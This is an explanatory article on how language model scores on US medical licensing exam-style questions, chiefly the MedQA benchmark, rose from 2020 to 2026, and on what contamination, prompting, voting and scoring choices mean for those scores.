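# AI scores on US medical licensing exam questions, 2020 to 2026: how they rose and what the rise shows

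## The licensing exam, the question sets and what a score means

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is a three-step examination for people who want a licence to practise medicine in the United States. Since 2020, researchers and companies have also tested language models on questions in the same style. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from very large amounts of text. On MedQA, the most widely used set of these questions, the best score rose from 36.7% in 2020 to about 96% in 2026, where guessing would earn 25%. The term "arms race" describes how developers announced many of these scores in competition with one another. No model sits the examination itself because the live questions are secret, so the published scores come from sample questions, practice questions or imitations.

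### The three steps and the pass mark

Candidates usually take Step 1 after the second year of medical school. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a study of the errors that OpenAI's GPT-4 made on USMLE questions, describes Step 1 as a test of basic science applied to clinical scenarios. Step 2 tests the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 tests the knowledge needed to treat patients unsupervised. In 2025, 25,126 examinees from US MD-granting schools took Step 1 and 91% passed, according to USMLE's *Performance Data* page. Graduates of foreign medical schools who want to practise in the US take the same steps.

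A management committee sets the pass mark. Its members include medical school faculty, practising physicians, residents, people with experience on state medical boards and members of the public. According to ECFMG, the body that certifies foreign graduates, the committee reviews each step's pass mark in depth every three to four years. In the latest change, in June 2025, it raised the pass mark for Step 2 CK, the "clinical knowledge" exam, from 214 to 218 on a three-digit scale, according to USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025). The *USMLE Scoring Guide* from Kaplan, a test-preparation company, lists the Step 3 pass mark as 200. USMLE has reported Step 1 results only as pass or fail since January 2022.

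These marks represent a fixed level of proficiency, so there is no quota of passes. Candidates receive different sets of questions, known as forms, and statistical adjustment keeps the required level the same across forms. A harder form therefore takes fewer correct answers to pass, so the familiar "60%" is only a rough equivalent. USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* page gives the typical requirement as approximately 60 percent of items correct, varying by step and by form. On Step 3, performance on simulated cases also counts and can decide the result.

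For a language model, a score of 60% is an even rougher equivalent of a pass, because the public question sets mix the steps together, contain no case simulations, and have never gone through the adjustment that ties a real form to the pass mark. A model that scores 61% has "passed" only by a rule of thumb. The rule may still be useful. Qiao Jin, a medical AI researcher, treats 60% on MedQA as a quick way to rule out models that aren't worth a clinical evaluation, but not as evidence that the remaining models are clinically useful.

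### MedQA and its neighbours

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, introduced MedQA, a collection of 61,097 exam questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, which the paper's appendix says the team scraped from three exam-preparation websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. The paper describes them as a mixture of real exam problems and mock ones, all free to read online, but doesn't give the proportions. Because live USMLE questions are secret, most of the English set is probably mock questions. Later papers often attribute the set to the exam's own makers. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) names the National Board of Medical Examiners as the source.

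After removing duplicates, the team randomly divided the English questions into 10,178 for training models, 1,272 for choosing settings during development and 1,273 for the final test. Researchers usually use "MedQA score" to mean the percentage correct on those 1,273. Because the division was random, the test questions come from the same websites as the training questions, so training also gives a model practice with the style of the test questions.

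The source questions had five options. To stay within fair use, the team shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four. A five-option version also circulates. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, because guessing earns 20% with five options and 25% with four, and the random deletion removes the most tempting wrong option about a quarter of the time. Almost all the questions are case descriptions. In a sample of 100 from the development set, 98 described a patient and asked for something such as a diagnosis, treatment or mechanism, and two asked for a single fact.

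The USMLE programme offers official sample questions as free downloads, and some include images. The set is small, and studies often use only part of it. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, a comparison of four chatbots, used ten questions from the Step 1 file. When the company OpenEvidence (2023) announced a score above 90% "on the USMLE", it had used the official sample exam from 2022. That score is not directly comparable with MedQA scores, although news reports present the two in much the same way.

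Three other question sets often appear alongside MedQA. MedMCQA (2022) contains about 194,000 questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams and mock tests, most of them short and factual. In PubMedQA, the model reads the abstract of a research article and answers a question with yes, no or maybe, so the set tests reading more than recall of medical facts. MMLU, a general test, covers 57 subjects, including six in medicine or biology, and its "professional medicine" part consists of USMLE practice questions.

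Even scores labelled MedQA can be based on different questions. Stanford's medical benchmark suite uses 1,000 MedQA questions, according to Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA* page. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard by a company that tests models, uses 2,000 chosen at random. The English test set has only 1,273 questions, so some of those 2,000 must come from elsewhere in the collection.

### From a vignette to a scored letter

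One of Jin and colleagues' examples describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend, but on a recent trip to Cancún he had unprotected sex with someone else. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. He has no rash or penile lesions. His urine contains white blood cells and leukocyte esterase, an enzyme those cells release, but no blood, glucose, protein or casts (tiny cylinders formed in the kidney). A urine culture is negative. The choices for the most likely cause are (A) *Chlamydia trachomatis*, (B) systemic lupus erythematosus, (C) *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and (D) *Treponema pallidum*.

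White cells and pain suggest inflammation in the urinary tract. An ordinary bladder infection would normally grow in the culture, so the more likely cause is an organism that routine culture misses. Chlamydia is one, and the patient could have been exposed to it on the trip. Routine culture can also miss tuberculosis, but tuberculosis tends to develop slowly and nothing in the history suggests contact with it. Lupus that had reached the kidneys would usually leave protein, blood or casts in the urine. *Treponema pallidum* causes syphilis, whose typical early sign is a sore, and the examination found none. The diabetes and the mother's arthritis don't help identify the cause. The answer key, meaning the option the dataset records as correct, is A.

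A model gets one point for answering A and none for any other letter. Accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of questions. A model that reaches A through faulty reasoning or by guessing gets the same point as one that follows the steps above.

Researchers also have to decide how to extract the letter from the model's output. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability. Chatbots write sentences instead, so a second program has to find the letter in them. This step can fail badly. Vals AI lists Cohere's Command R+ model at 2.65%, about a tenth of what guessing would earn, and notes that the model had trouble with the requested answer format and sometimes left out the letter.

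Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting recur in the history of these scores. In few-shot prompting, the tester places a few solved questions (often five) before the real one to show the model the format and the kind of answer wanted. A prompt with no examples is called "zero-shot". In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Liévin, Hother and colleagues did this in two steps in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022). They first added the words "Let's think step by step" and let the model write, then asked it to choose a letter from A to D based on what it had written.

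Ensembling means asking a model the same question many times and combining its answers. Liévin and colleagues generated up to 100 chains of thought per question, with some randomness so that they varied, and counted how often each option was the answer. If 58 of the 100 ended in A, then A had an estimated probability of 0.58 and became the final answer. The method helps when a model's wrong answers are spread over several options while its correct answers agree. It also multiplies the computation needed, and it differs from the exam, where human candidates answer each question only once.

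### How much of a difference is noise

A test set is a sample from all the questions that someone might have written, so a score carries sampling error. For accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

and 1.96 times that gives the usual 95% margin. At 95% on MedQA's 1,273 questions, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,273), or about 0.0061. The margin is therefore plus or minus 1.2 points, about 15 questions. It widens to 2.7 points for a score near 60%, where the outcome of each question is less certain. With only 100 questions, a score of 95% carries a margin of more than 4 points.

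When two models answer the same questions, a tester can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions on which they differ. But announcements rarely include that detail, and without it a half-point gap between two companies' MedQA scores means little. The formula also accounts only for chance, not for a wrong answer key, a program that misreads the model's answer letter, or a model that has seen the questions before.

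Near the top of the scale, the differences between models are smaller than these margins. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark can no longer tell them apart. Vals AI has retired its MedQA leaderboard for that reason. The attainable maximum is somewhat below 100% because some of the recorded answers are wrong.

Human scores also vary by chance. USMLE guidelines put the error for Step 2 CK at about 7 points on the three-digit scale, so a candidate who retook the exam with different questions, having learned and forgotten nothing, would score within 7 points of the first result about two thirds of the time.

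### Where the human reference scores come from

Papers on MedQA usually report two human scores, 60% for passing and 87% for an "expert". The pass figure is the exam programme's own approximation. The expert figure comes from the MMLU paper, in which Hendrycks and colleagues state, without giving a source, that test-takers at the 95th percentile get around 87% on US medical licensing exams. Liévin and colleagues took the figure from that paper, and *AgentClinic* (2024), a benchmark of simulated consultations, cites them when it gives 87% as the human expert score.

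So the "expert" is an exam candidate who does better than 95% of the others, not a practising specialist. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the figure for their own professional medicine questions, not for MedQA. Their questions seem to be easier, at least for models. In tests by Liévin and colleagues, Codex, an OpenAI model of 2022, scored about 70% on those questions and 56% on MedQA. Jin and colleagues had deliberately left out a human score for MedQA, saying that examinees vary too much, from nearly full marks to failure. The borrowed figures were still in use in November 2026, when Nananukul and Kejriwal judged fourteen models against a 60% pass mark and a human-expert bar in *From Small to Large* (2026).

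*MedXpertQA* (2025), a harder question set, has a better human baseline. It calculated its human score from the recorded answers of medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams, with at least 500 responses for a large share of the questions. The students and trainees scored between 41% and 46%, depending on the category. The 87% used for MedQA is an unsourced estimate for a different set of questions, so "above expert level" on MedQA only means above that estimate.

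### Five readings of a rising score

Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model can get the same score by reasoning through a case, recognising the answer among the options or remembering the question. A rise in scores over the years could also come from tuning models to the test or from changes in how testers run it.

A newer model may score higher because it knows more medicine or reasons better with it, as the announcements imply. If so, the gain should also appear on an exam first published after the model's training data ended, and most of it should remain when the tester removes the answer options.

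Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. MedQA has been public since 2020, and its questions were free to read on preparation websites before that. Developers train on text gathered from the web in bulk, so they can include test questions without intending to cheat. Contamination does not prove that a score is inflated, because the model might have answered the questions correctly without it. This makes it much harder to establish how much contamination raised a score than whether it occurred.

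Overfitting to a benchmark means tuning a model or its prompt to one test in a way that raises its score there but not on other tests of the same ability. It can happen even if no test questions have leaked. Griot and colleagues compare two small medical models. Meerkat-7B, trained on synthetic exam questions, beat its base model by 18.6% on medical benchmarks, while Meditron-7B gained only 4% from a much larger body of clinical text. Training on exam questions evidently raises benchmark scores, but other tests are needed to show whether it taught the model medicine or exam technique. Prompts can overfit too, if a tester tries dozens and reports the one that did best on the test questions. Liévin and colleagues avoided this by comparing their 30 reasoning prompts on separate validation questions.

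Using the answer options to rule out wrong answers is another separate skill. In the chlamydia question, three of the options are microbes and one is an autoimmune disease, so a reader who noticed only that the patient had an infection could rule out lupus. Good candidates do this too, so human exam scores also partly reflect this skill. A doctor seeing a patient, however, is not given four possible diagnoses to choose from.

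The last possibility is a change in the test setup, meaning the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools allowed, the method of extracting the answer or the choice of questions. Such a change can shift scores by more than the gap between generations of models. Vals AI lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 43.3% on MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models, including one of the same name, and all scored at least 67.5% on MedQA. The two tests used different selections of questions, but with samples of this size, chance could explain only a few points of the gap, which is at least 24 points.

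## From near guessing to a passing mark, 2020 to early 2023

When Jin and colleagues released MedQA in 2020, they tested two kinds of program on it. One was a search engine for 18 medical textbooks. For each question, it ran four searches, each combining the question with one answer option, and picked the option whose search found the closest matches. Without any training on the questions, it scored 36.1%, about 11 percentage points better than guessing.

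The other kind was a language model based on BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text but does not write it. The team fine-tuned several versions, training them further on MedQA's own training questions, and gave each one the paragraphs that the search had found. The original BERT scored 34.3%. BioBERT-large, which was also trained on biomedical papers, scored 36.7%, the best result in the paper. The margin of error for that score on 1,273 questions is about 2.6 points, so the test could not show that BioBERT-large was better than the search engine.

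The weak point was the search. Medical experts checked samples of 100 development questions and found that the textbooks held enough information to answer 88% of them. But the 25 paragraphs that the search ranked highest held complete evidence for only 24% and no evidence for 68%. Matching words works when a case describes distinctive symptoms, such as headaches on alternating sides that get worse with light and noise, but works badly when the symptoms are common to many diseases. It also fails when a question asks how to treat an unnamed disease, because word matching can't make the diagnosis needed to look up the treatment.

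Over the next two years, researchers raised the score with models trained on more medical text or more structured text. BioLinkBERT, trained on documents together with those they link to, reached 45.1%. DRAGON added a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, and reached 47.5%. PubMedGPT scored highest, at 50.3% in late 2022, according to the comparison in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022). Up to this point, training on biomedical papers seemed to matter more than size. PubMedGPT was trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers. GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size, scored 33.3%, and Galactica, a science model more than 40 times larger, scored 44.4%.

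### Larger models and new prompts

In 2022 the best results began to come from very large general models, which testers adapted through the prompt rather than by fine-tuning on MedQA. The clearest evidence on size comes from Singhal and colleagues, who tested three versions of Google's PaLM with five solved questions in the prompt. PaLM scored 25.7% with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), 40.9% with 62 billion and 58.9% with 540 billion. The smallest version's score was about what guessing would give. The largest beat PubMedGPT by more than 8 points, although it was not a medical model.

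The team also tested Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions so that a model learns to do what a prompt asks. Instruction tuning added 9.7 points to the score of the smallest version, 5.2 to the middle one and only 1.4 to the largest, which went from 58.9% to 60.3%. Most of the rise to 60% therefore came from size. The smaller versions may have gained more from instruction tuning because they had more trouble with the form of the task.

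Larger models can also memorise more of their training text, so part of the gain from size could come from contamination. Singhal and colleagues concluded that memorisation alone did not explain the gain, because in an earlier study of PaLM the largest version beat the smallest by similar amounts whether or not the testers removed questions that had appeared in the training data. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the earlier study used other benchmarks, so it can't show how much of MedQA the model had seen.

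Liévin and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's models. A small version of GPT-3 scored at most 27.9% and the largest early version 40.2%. InstructGPT, tuned to follow instructions, reached 47.1%, and Codex, tuned on program code, reached 52.9%.

The researchers began in July 2022 with InstructGPT and tried to raise its score by changing the prompt. When asked directly for the letter of the answer, the model scored 46.0%. Five chain-of-thought prompts, which made it reason before answering, averaged 46.1%, so reasoning by itself made no measurable difference. Adding Wikipedia passages to the direct prompt raised the score to 47.3%. The best result, 53.1%, came from a majority vote over the answers from twelve different prompts.

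Although the written reasoning did not raise the score, a medical expert on the team used it to check how the model reached its answers. The expert examined 50 chains of thought, 16 that led to the right letter and 34 that led to a wrong one. Two of the 16 contained a reasoning error and four showed wrong or insufficient knowledge, yet all 16 would have earned a full point. Of the 34 chains that led to a wrong letter, 65% correctly included some relevant medical fact. In nearly half of the 34, the model never narrowed the options to one, but the second prompt still made it name a letter. InstructGPT also named D more often than D was correct. The researchers suspected that it fell back on a default letter when its reasoning did not settle on one option.

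### Passing by majority vote

In December 2022 Liévin and colleagues added results for Codex. They gave it five solved questions with written reasoning and took a vote among 100 answers to each test question. It scored 60.2%, which they described as passing. That is 766 correct answers out of 1,273, two more than a 60% mark requires, and the score has a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points either way. In a 2023 update they used a vote among 50 answers and reached 62.5% with Llama 2, a model from Meta that anyone could download.

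Singhal and colleagues got a larger gain from fewer votes per question. Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% with five solved questions in the prompt, whether or not those examples included written reasoning. A vote over 11 chains of thought per question raised the score to 67.6%, or about 93 more questions correct. But on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, voting lowered the score from 79.0% to 75.2%.

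The paper's main result was a lead of more than 17 points over PubMedGPT. Without the vote, the lead would have been 10 points, so the vote accounted for over 40% of it. Flan-PaLM's score fell from 67.6% to 62.0% when the questions had five options instead of four. The 67.6% record belongs to Flan-PaLM, though later papers, including Liévin and colleagues' own update, credit it to Med-PaLM, a medical version of Flan-PaLM that the team built to write better long answers.

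Agreement among the votes also roughly indicated how far to trust each answer. In a separate run with 41 answers per question, the team discarded the 45% of questions on which the answers agreed least. Flan-PaLM got 82.5% of the remaining questions right. Exam candidates cannot skip nearly half the questions, but a program that can identify its doubtful answers would be useful in a clinic.

GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 overtook these scores within months. All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in September 2026, including one with only 4 billion parameters, beat Flan-PaLM's record or fell less than a point short of it.

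### ChatGPT takes the sample exam

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, a group led by researchers at AnsibleHealth, a US healthcare company, posted a paper on ChatGPT's performance on the USMLE and listed ChatGPT as an author. The final version, which did not list ChatGPT as an author, appeared in February 2023. The paper became the main source for the claim that ChatGPT had passed the exam.

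Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, tested ChatGPT on 376 sample questions that the exam programme had released in June 2022. ChatGPT's training data ended before then, and the team searched Google for a random selection of the questions to check that they had not been online earlier. This was an advantage over MedQA, because the sample was close to an exam that the model could not have seen in training. The team removed every question with an image or graph, since ChatGPT could read only text. The paper reports that 350 questions remained, though its counts for the three steps add up to 343.

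The researchers asked each question in three ways, starting a new chat each time. The first version removed the options and asked an open question, such as what the diagnosis would be. The second gave the question and options as printed. The third included the options and also told ChatGPT to justify its choice and explain why the others were wrong. Two physicians judged each answer accurate, inaccurate or, if ChatGPT had not given a clear answer, indeterminate. The paper reports every score both with and without the indeterminate answers in the total.

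| Way of asking | Step 1 (dropped / kept) | Step 2 CK (dropped / kept) | Step 3 (dropped / kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, no options | 75.0% / 45.4% | 61.5% / 54.1% | 68.8% / 61.5% |
| Options as printed | 55.8% / 36.1% | 59.1% / 56.9% | 61.3% / 55.7% |
| Options, with reasons required | 64.5% / 41.2% | 52.4% / 49.5% | 65.2% / 59.8% |

Six of the nine scores are above 60% when indeterminate answers are excluded, but only one is when they are included. The second row is closest to the real exam, and there ChatGPT passes one step if indeterminate answers are excluded and none if they are included.

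The Step 1 percentages in that row are consistent with ChatGPT answering 43 of 119 questions correctly and giving indeterminate answers to 42. Counting every question gives a score of 43/119, or 36.1%. Excluding the indeterminate answers raises it to 43/77, or 55.8%, with no additional correct answers. On Step 3, excluding them raises the score from 68/122, or 55.7%, to 68/111, or 61.3%, which changes the result from a fail to a pass.

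A human candidate gets no point for a blank answer, so the lower figures are the fair comparison with the pass mark. An unsure candidate can guess and may be lucky, though, while ChatGPT was free to hedge. Random guesses on the 42 unclear Step 1 answers, with five options each, would have added about 8 correct answers and raised the score to about 43%, still far short of a pass. Dropping the unclear answers probably also made the test easier, if ChatGPT hedged more often on questions it found hard.

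The open questions produced the highest Step 1 score, which is surprising because seeing the answer options usually helps. The marking may partly explain this, since graders have more room for judgement with free text, and the two physicians agreed less often on the open answers than on the multiple-choice ones.

The preprint reported lower scores than the published paper but made a stronger claim. It described ChatGPT as "comfortably within the passing range", although none of its nine scores reached 60% when indeterminate answers were included. The published paper says only that ChatGPT "approaches" that range.

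### A second study with different results

Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT. They used the official sample questions for Steps 1 and 2, excluding those with images or tables, and 200 questions from AMBOSS, one of the three websites that supplied MedQA. They also tested two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

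| Question set | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official sample, Step 1 (87 questions) | 25.3% | 51.7% | 64.4% |
| Official sample, Step 2 (102 questions) | 18.6% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| AMBOSS, Step 1 (100 questions) | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| AMBOSS, Step 2 (100 questions) | 17% | 35% | 42% |

Gilson and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had reached the equivalent of a passing score for a third-year medical student. They based this on one of the four question sets, where ChatGPT answered 56 of 87 questions (64%) correctly. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the true score could be well below 60%.

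The AMBOSS questions are harder, so scores on them are much lower and the 60% mark does not apply. ChatGPT scored 44% on the Step 1 set, which placed it at the 30th percentile of AMBOSS users. Its accuracy there fell from 9 out of 14 on the easiest questions to 0 out of 9 on the hardest. With the hint that AMBOSS offers to students who get stuck, its score rose to 56%, the 66th percentile. *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?*, a later and larger study, reported that the same generation of ChatGPT scored 56.9% on 1,840 AMBOSS questions for Step 3.

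The two studies' results differ most on the official Step 1 questions. Both groups took the questions from the same public sample and tested the same chatbot within weeks of each other. The chatbot scored 64.4% in Gilson and colleagues' study and 36.1% in Kung and colleagues' study, or 55.8% with indeterminate answers excluded. The groups kept different numbers of questions and worded their prompts differently. About a third of the answers in Kung and colleagues' study were indeterminate, while Gilson and colleagues reported every answer as correct or incorrect. The 28-point gap between these two tests of the same chatbot is larger than the gap between PubMedGPT and Flan-PaLM.

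### The headlines and the exam board's reply

In January 2023 MedPage Today, a medical news site, ran the headline "AI passes U.S. Medical Licensing Exam". The American Medical Association later published *ChatGPT passed the USMLE. What does it mean for med ed?*. On 10 February the exam programme, USMLE (2023), replied that MedQA came from test-preparation companies unconnected with the exam. It added that the official practice questions did not cover the whole exam, and that the studies had left out pictures, heart sounds and the simulated cases. It called the evidence for a pass insufficient, but said it would not be surprised if AI models improved dramatically.

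The National Board of Medical Examiners, one of the two organisations behind the USMLE, then ran its own test. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT all 377 official sample questions three times each in February and March 2023. They marked an answer correct only if ChatGPT named the option in the answer key as the single right one. A vague answer, or one that named two options, counted as wrong, as it would for a candidate.

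| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (120 questions) | 60.8% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Step 2 CK (120 questions) | 70.8% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| Step 3 (137 questions) | 59.1% | 58.4% | 63.5% |

Even under this strict rule, ChatGPT did better than in either earlier study, possibly because OpenAI had updated it since then. Yaneva and colleagues judged the results consistent with a pass on the multiple-choice parts of Step 1 and Step 2 CK. They did not extend this to Step 3, because the sample questions for that step were easier than a real exam form and the study did not include the simulated cases. So by the spring of 2023 the headlines were roughly right about two of the three steps, although the study most often cited for them had not shown this.

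Across the repeated runs, ChatGPT got 76 of the 377 questions (20%) right in some runs and wrong in others. These changes largely cancelled out, so its total score stayed between 63% and 66%, but its Step 3 score varied enough to cross the 60% line. A student who asked ChatGPT one of those 76 questions could get a right or a wrong explanation depending on the attempt, and it sounded equally confident in both.

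The board knew how many candidates had answered each sample question correctly, which outside researchers did not, because every question had once appeared in a real exam. A question's difficulty for candidates was only weakly correlated with its difficulty for ChatGPT on Steps 1 and 2 CK (0.22 and 0.23), and almost uncorrelated on Step 3 (0.03). ChatGPT was especially weak on statistics, epidemiology, research ethics and regulation, where it answered about a third of the questions correctly, compared with two thirds in other subjects. A candidate and a chatbot with the same total score can therefore have quite different gaps in their knowledge.

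ChatGPT also answered 52 questions that refer to an image it could not see. It got between 41% and 75% of them right, depending on the step and the run, sometimes after describing a graph that it had made up. The study could not show whether the text often contained enough information to find the answer or the model had learned which images usually go with such cases.

Passing is also a modest standard. The average first-time candidate from an accredited US medical school scores about two standard deviations above the pass mark, so ChatGPT still scored well below a typical medical student.

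### Doctors rate the long answers

The paper in which Singhal and colleagues reported Flan-PaLM's record also covered questions without answer options, for which the model has to write an answer. Their MultiMedQA suite combined MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical parts of MMLU with three sets of these open questions, all of them health questions that members of the public ask. One set, HealthSearchQA, was new and came from common web searches, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?"

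The team chose 140 of the public's questions and collected an answer to each from Flan-PaLM, from Med-PaLM and from clinicians. Nine other clinicians then rated the answers without knowing their source. The ratings are rough, because only one clinician rated each answer and harm is partly a matter of opinion.

Flan-PaLM had just set the MedQA record and "passed" with more than 7 points to spare, but it did badly when raters compared its answers with clinicians' answers. According to the journal version of *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), the raters found 61.9% of its answers in line with scientific consensus, against 92.9% of the clinicians' answers. They judged that 29.7% of its answers could lead to harm, against 5.7% for the clinicians.

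The team built Med-PaLM to try to close the gap. A panel of clinicians wrote example answers, and the team used 40 of them to train a short string of numbers placed before every prompt, leaving Flan-PaLM itself unchanged. With this addition, 92.6% of the answers agreed with consensus and 5.9% were potentially harmful, close to the clinicians' results. Forty examples can't add much medical knowledge, so Flan-PaLM probably already contained most of it, but its long answers had not reflected it well.

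Raters found inappropriate or incorrect material in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, slightly more than the 16.1% for Flan-PaLM and far more than the 1.4% for clinicians. But Med-PaLM left out important information in only about 15% of its answers, compared with nearly half for Flan-PaLM. Singhal and colleagues suggested that Med-PaLM's longer answers explained both differences, because they covered more but gave it more chances to be wrong.

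## GPT-4, Med-PaLM 2 and the contest over prompting, 2023 to mid-2024

Flan-PaLM's record of 67.6% on MedQA lasted about three months. By mid-2024, Google had traded the lead with a group from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the best score was 91.1%. The systems in the table all answered the same 1,273 four-option questions, but they differed in base model, medical training, and the amount of help and number of attempts the testers gave them. A "call" is one request to the model, so a system that makes five calls per question gets five attempts before answering.

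| System | Base model | Medical training | Solved examples in the prompt | Calls per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4 | None | 5, picked at random | 1 | 81.4% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | PaLM 2 | Exam questions and a few long answers | 5, with reasoning by experts | 44 | 85.4% |
| Medprompt | GPT-4 | None | 5, the most similar training questions | 5 | 90.2% |
| Med-Gemini | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | MedQA questions with model-written reasoning, and some clinicians' texts | None | Several per round, up to 4 rounds, with web search | 91.1% |

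The best-known figure for Med-PaLM 2 is 86.5%, which came from a separate version that Google trained on MedQA alone.

### GPT-4 with plain prompts

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and six days later a team from Microsoft and OpenAI published its medical results in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023). The team used the simplest prompts it could. Each contained a line of instruction, five solved questions chosen at random from the rest of the same test set, and the new question. The team restricted GPT-4's output to the option letters, so it wrote no reasoning and needed only one call per question. GPT-4 scored 81.4%, or 78.9% without the solved examples. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 53.6% with the same five-example prompt.

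That gap of nearly 28 points comes from the difference between the models, since the questions, prompt and scoring were the same for both. It is harder to say why GPT-4 did so much better, because OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training data. Some of the gain could come from memorised questions, although the team's test for memorised text found none in the official exam material.

That material came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which sold the team 2,173 self-assessment questions and 376 sample questions. GPT-4 got 86.7% on each set with five examples in the prompt, and 83.8% and 84.3% with none (zero-shot). The paper's introduction wrongly labels the 86.7% averages "zero-shot". GPT-4 stayed above 80% on every step in all these runs, so this time the result did not depend on how anyone counted unclear answers. About one in seven questions referred to pictures,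 which the text-only model could not see. The team kept these questions, and GPT-4 got 70% of them right in the self-assessments and 80% in the sample exam.

Two attempts at better prompts made little difference. Asking GPT-4 to "think step by step" before answering did not raise its score on the sample exam. Giving it solved examples chosen by clinicians raised its MedQA score from 81.4% to 82.3%, well within the margin of error, and slightly lowered its score on the five-option version. Nori and colleagues concluded that the newest models might not need experts to pick their examples.

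OpenAI's training of GPT-4 to follow instructions and avoid harmful output had a larger effect on its score, though it had nothing to do with medicine. The team had access to GPT-4-base, the model before that training. With the same five-example prompt, it scored 86.1% on MedQA, 4.7 points above the public version. The later training probably didn't erase that much medical knowledge, but it may have made the model worse at expressing what it knew as a single-letter answer.

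The study also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For each answer on the official questions, the team recorded the probability that the model gave to the letter it chose. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct. At a similar level of confidence, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were correct. A doctor could therefore use GPT-4's probabilities to decide which answers to check, while GPT-3.5's would have misled them. The method works only where a tester can see the probability of each option, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 expresses suitable uncertainty when it writes a paragraph of advice.

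### Med-PaLM 2 and ensemble refinement

Google first announced Med-PaLM 2 on the day GPT-4 was released. The paper, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), followed in May. Its main results table gives the exact dates on which both companies' scores were announced. Google built Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning PaLM 2, the successor to the model underlying Flan-PaLM, on medical questions and answers.

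Three quarters of Med-PaLM 2's medical training mixture was multiple-choice exam questions. MedQA's 10,178 training questions, which came from the same three websites as its test questions, made up 37.5% of the mixture, and 182,822 questions from the Indian set MedMCQA made up another 37.5%. Each MedQA question therefore came up about 18 times as often as each MedMCQA question. The last quarter consisted of 64 long answers to health questions from the public, repeated many times.

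The team also introduced a new way of combining answers, called ensemble refinement:

1. The model answers the question 11 times, each time writing out its reasoning, with some randomness so that the answers vary.
2. The team puts all 11 explanations into a new prompt along with the question, and the model writes a fresh explanation and answer.
3. The model repeats the second step 33 times, and the most common answer wins.

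That makes 44 calls. In an ordinary vote, a careless explanation counts as much as a careful one. Suppose that on the chlamydia question, seven of the 11 explanations arrive at lupus because they leave out the urine findings, while the other four include those findings and arrive at the correct answer. The vote would go to lupus, but a model given all 11 explanations might still produce the correct answer.

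Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% when prompted with five plain examples and called once per question. Adding written reasoning and a vote over 11 answers raised the score to 83.7%, and ensemble refinement raised it to 85.4%. Changes to the test setup therefore added 5.7 points without any change to the model. Refinement may account for less than the full 1.7-point gain over the simpler method, because its final vote counted 33 answers rather than 11.

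The method lowered scores on some other tests. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, the score fell from 79.2% with plain examples to 75.0% with refinement. On MMLU's professional medicine questions, it fell from 95.2% to 92.3%. The paper's "best" column gives the highest score from any prompting method on each test, which slightly overstates the model's performance because nobody could know in advance which method would score highest.

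The 86.5% score came from a separate version of Med-PaLM 2 trained on MedQA alone, which Singhal and colleagues note was not adapted for answering the public's questions. The doctors in the paper rated the broader model instead. Across 1,066 health questions, they preferred its answers to those of physicians on every measure but one of the nine, inaccurate or irrelevant content. On a smaller set of 140 questions, its answers were more than twice as long as the physicians'. The paper's abstract reports the record score and the favourable ratings under the single name Med-PaLM 2, although they belong to different versions.

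Med-PaLM 2's lead over GPT-4-base was also small, at 86.5% to 86.1%, or five questions. Without the MedQA-only version, Google would have been slightly behind. With five plain examples in the prompt, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% and the public GPT-4 scored 81.4%.

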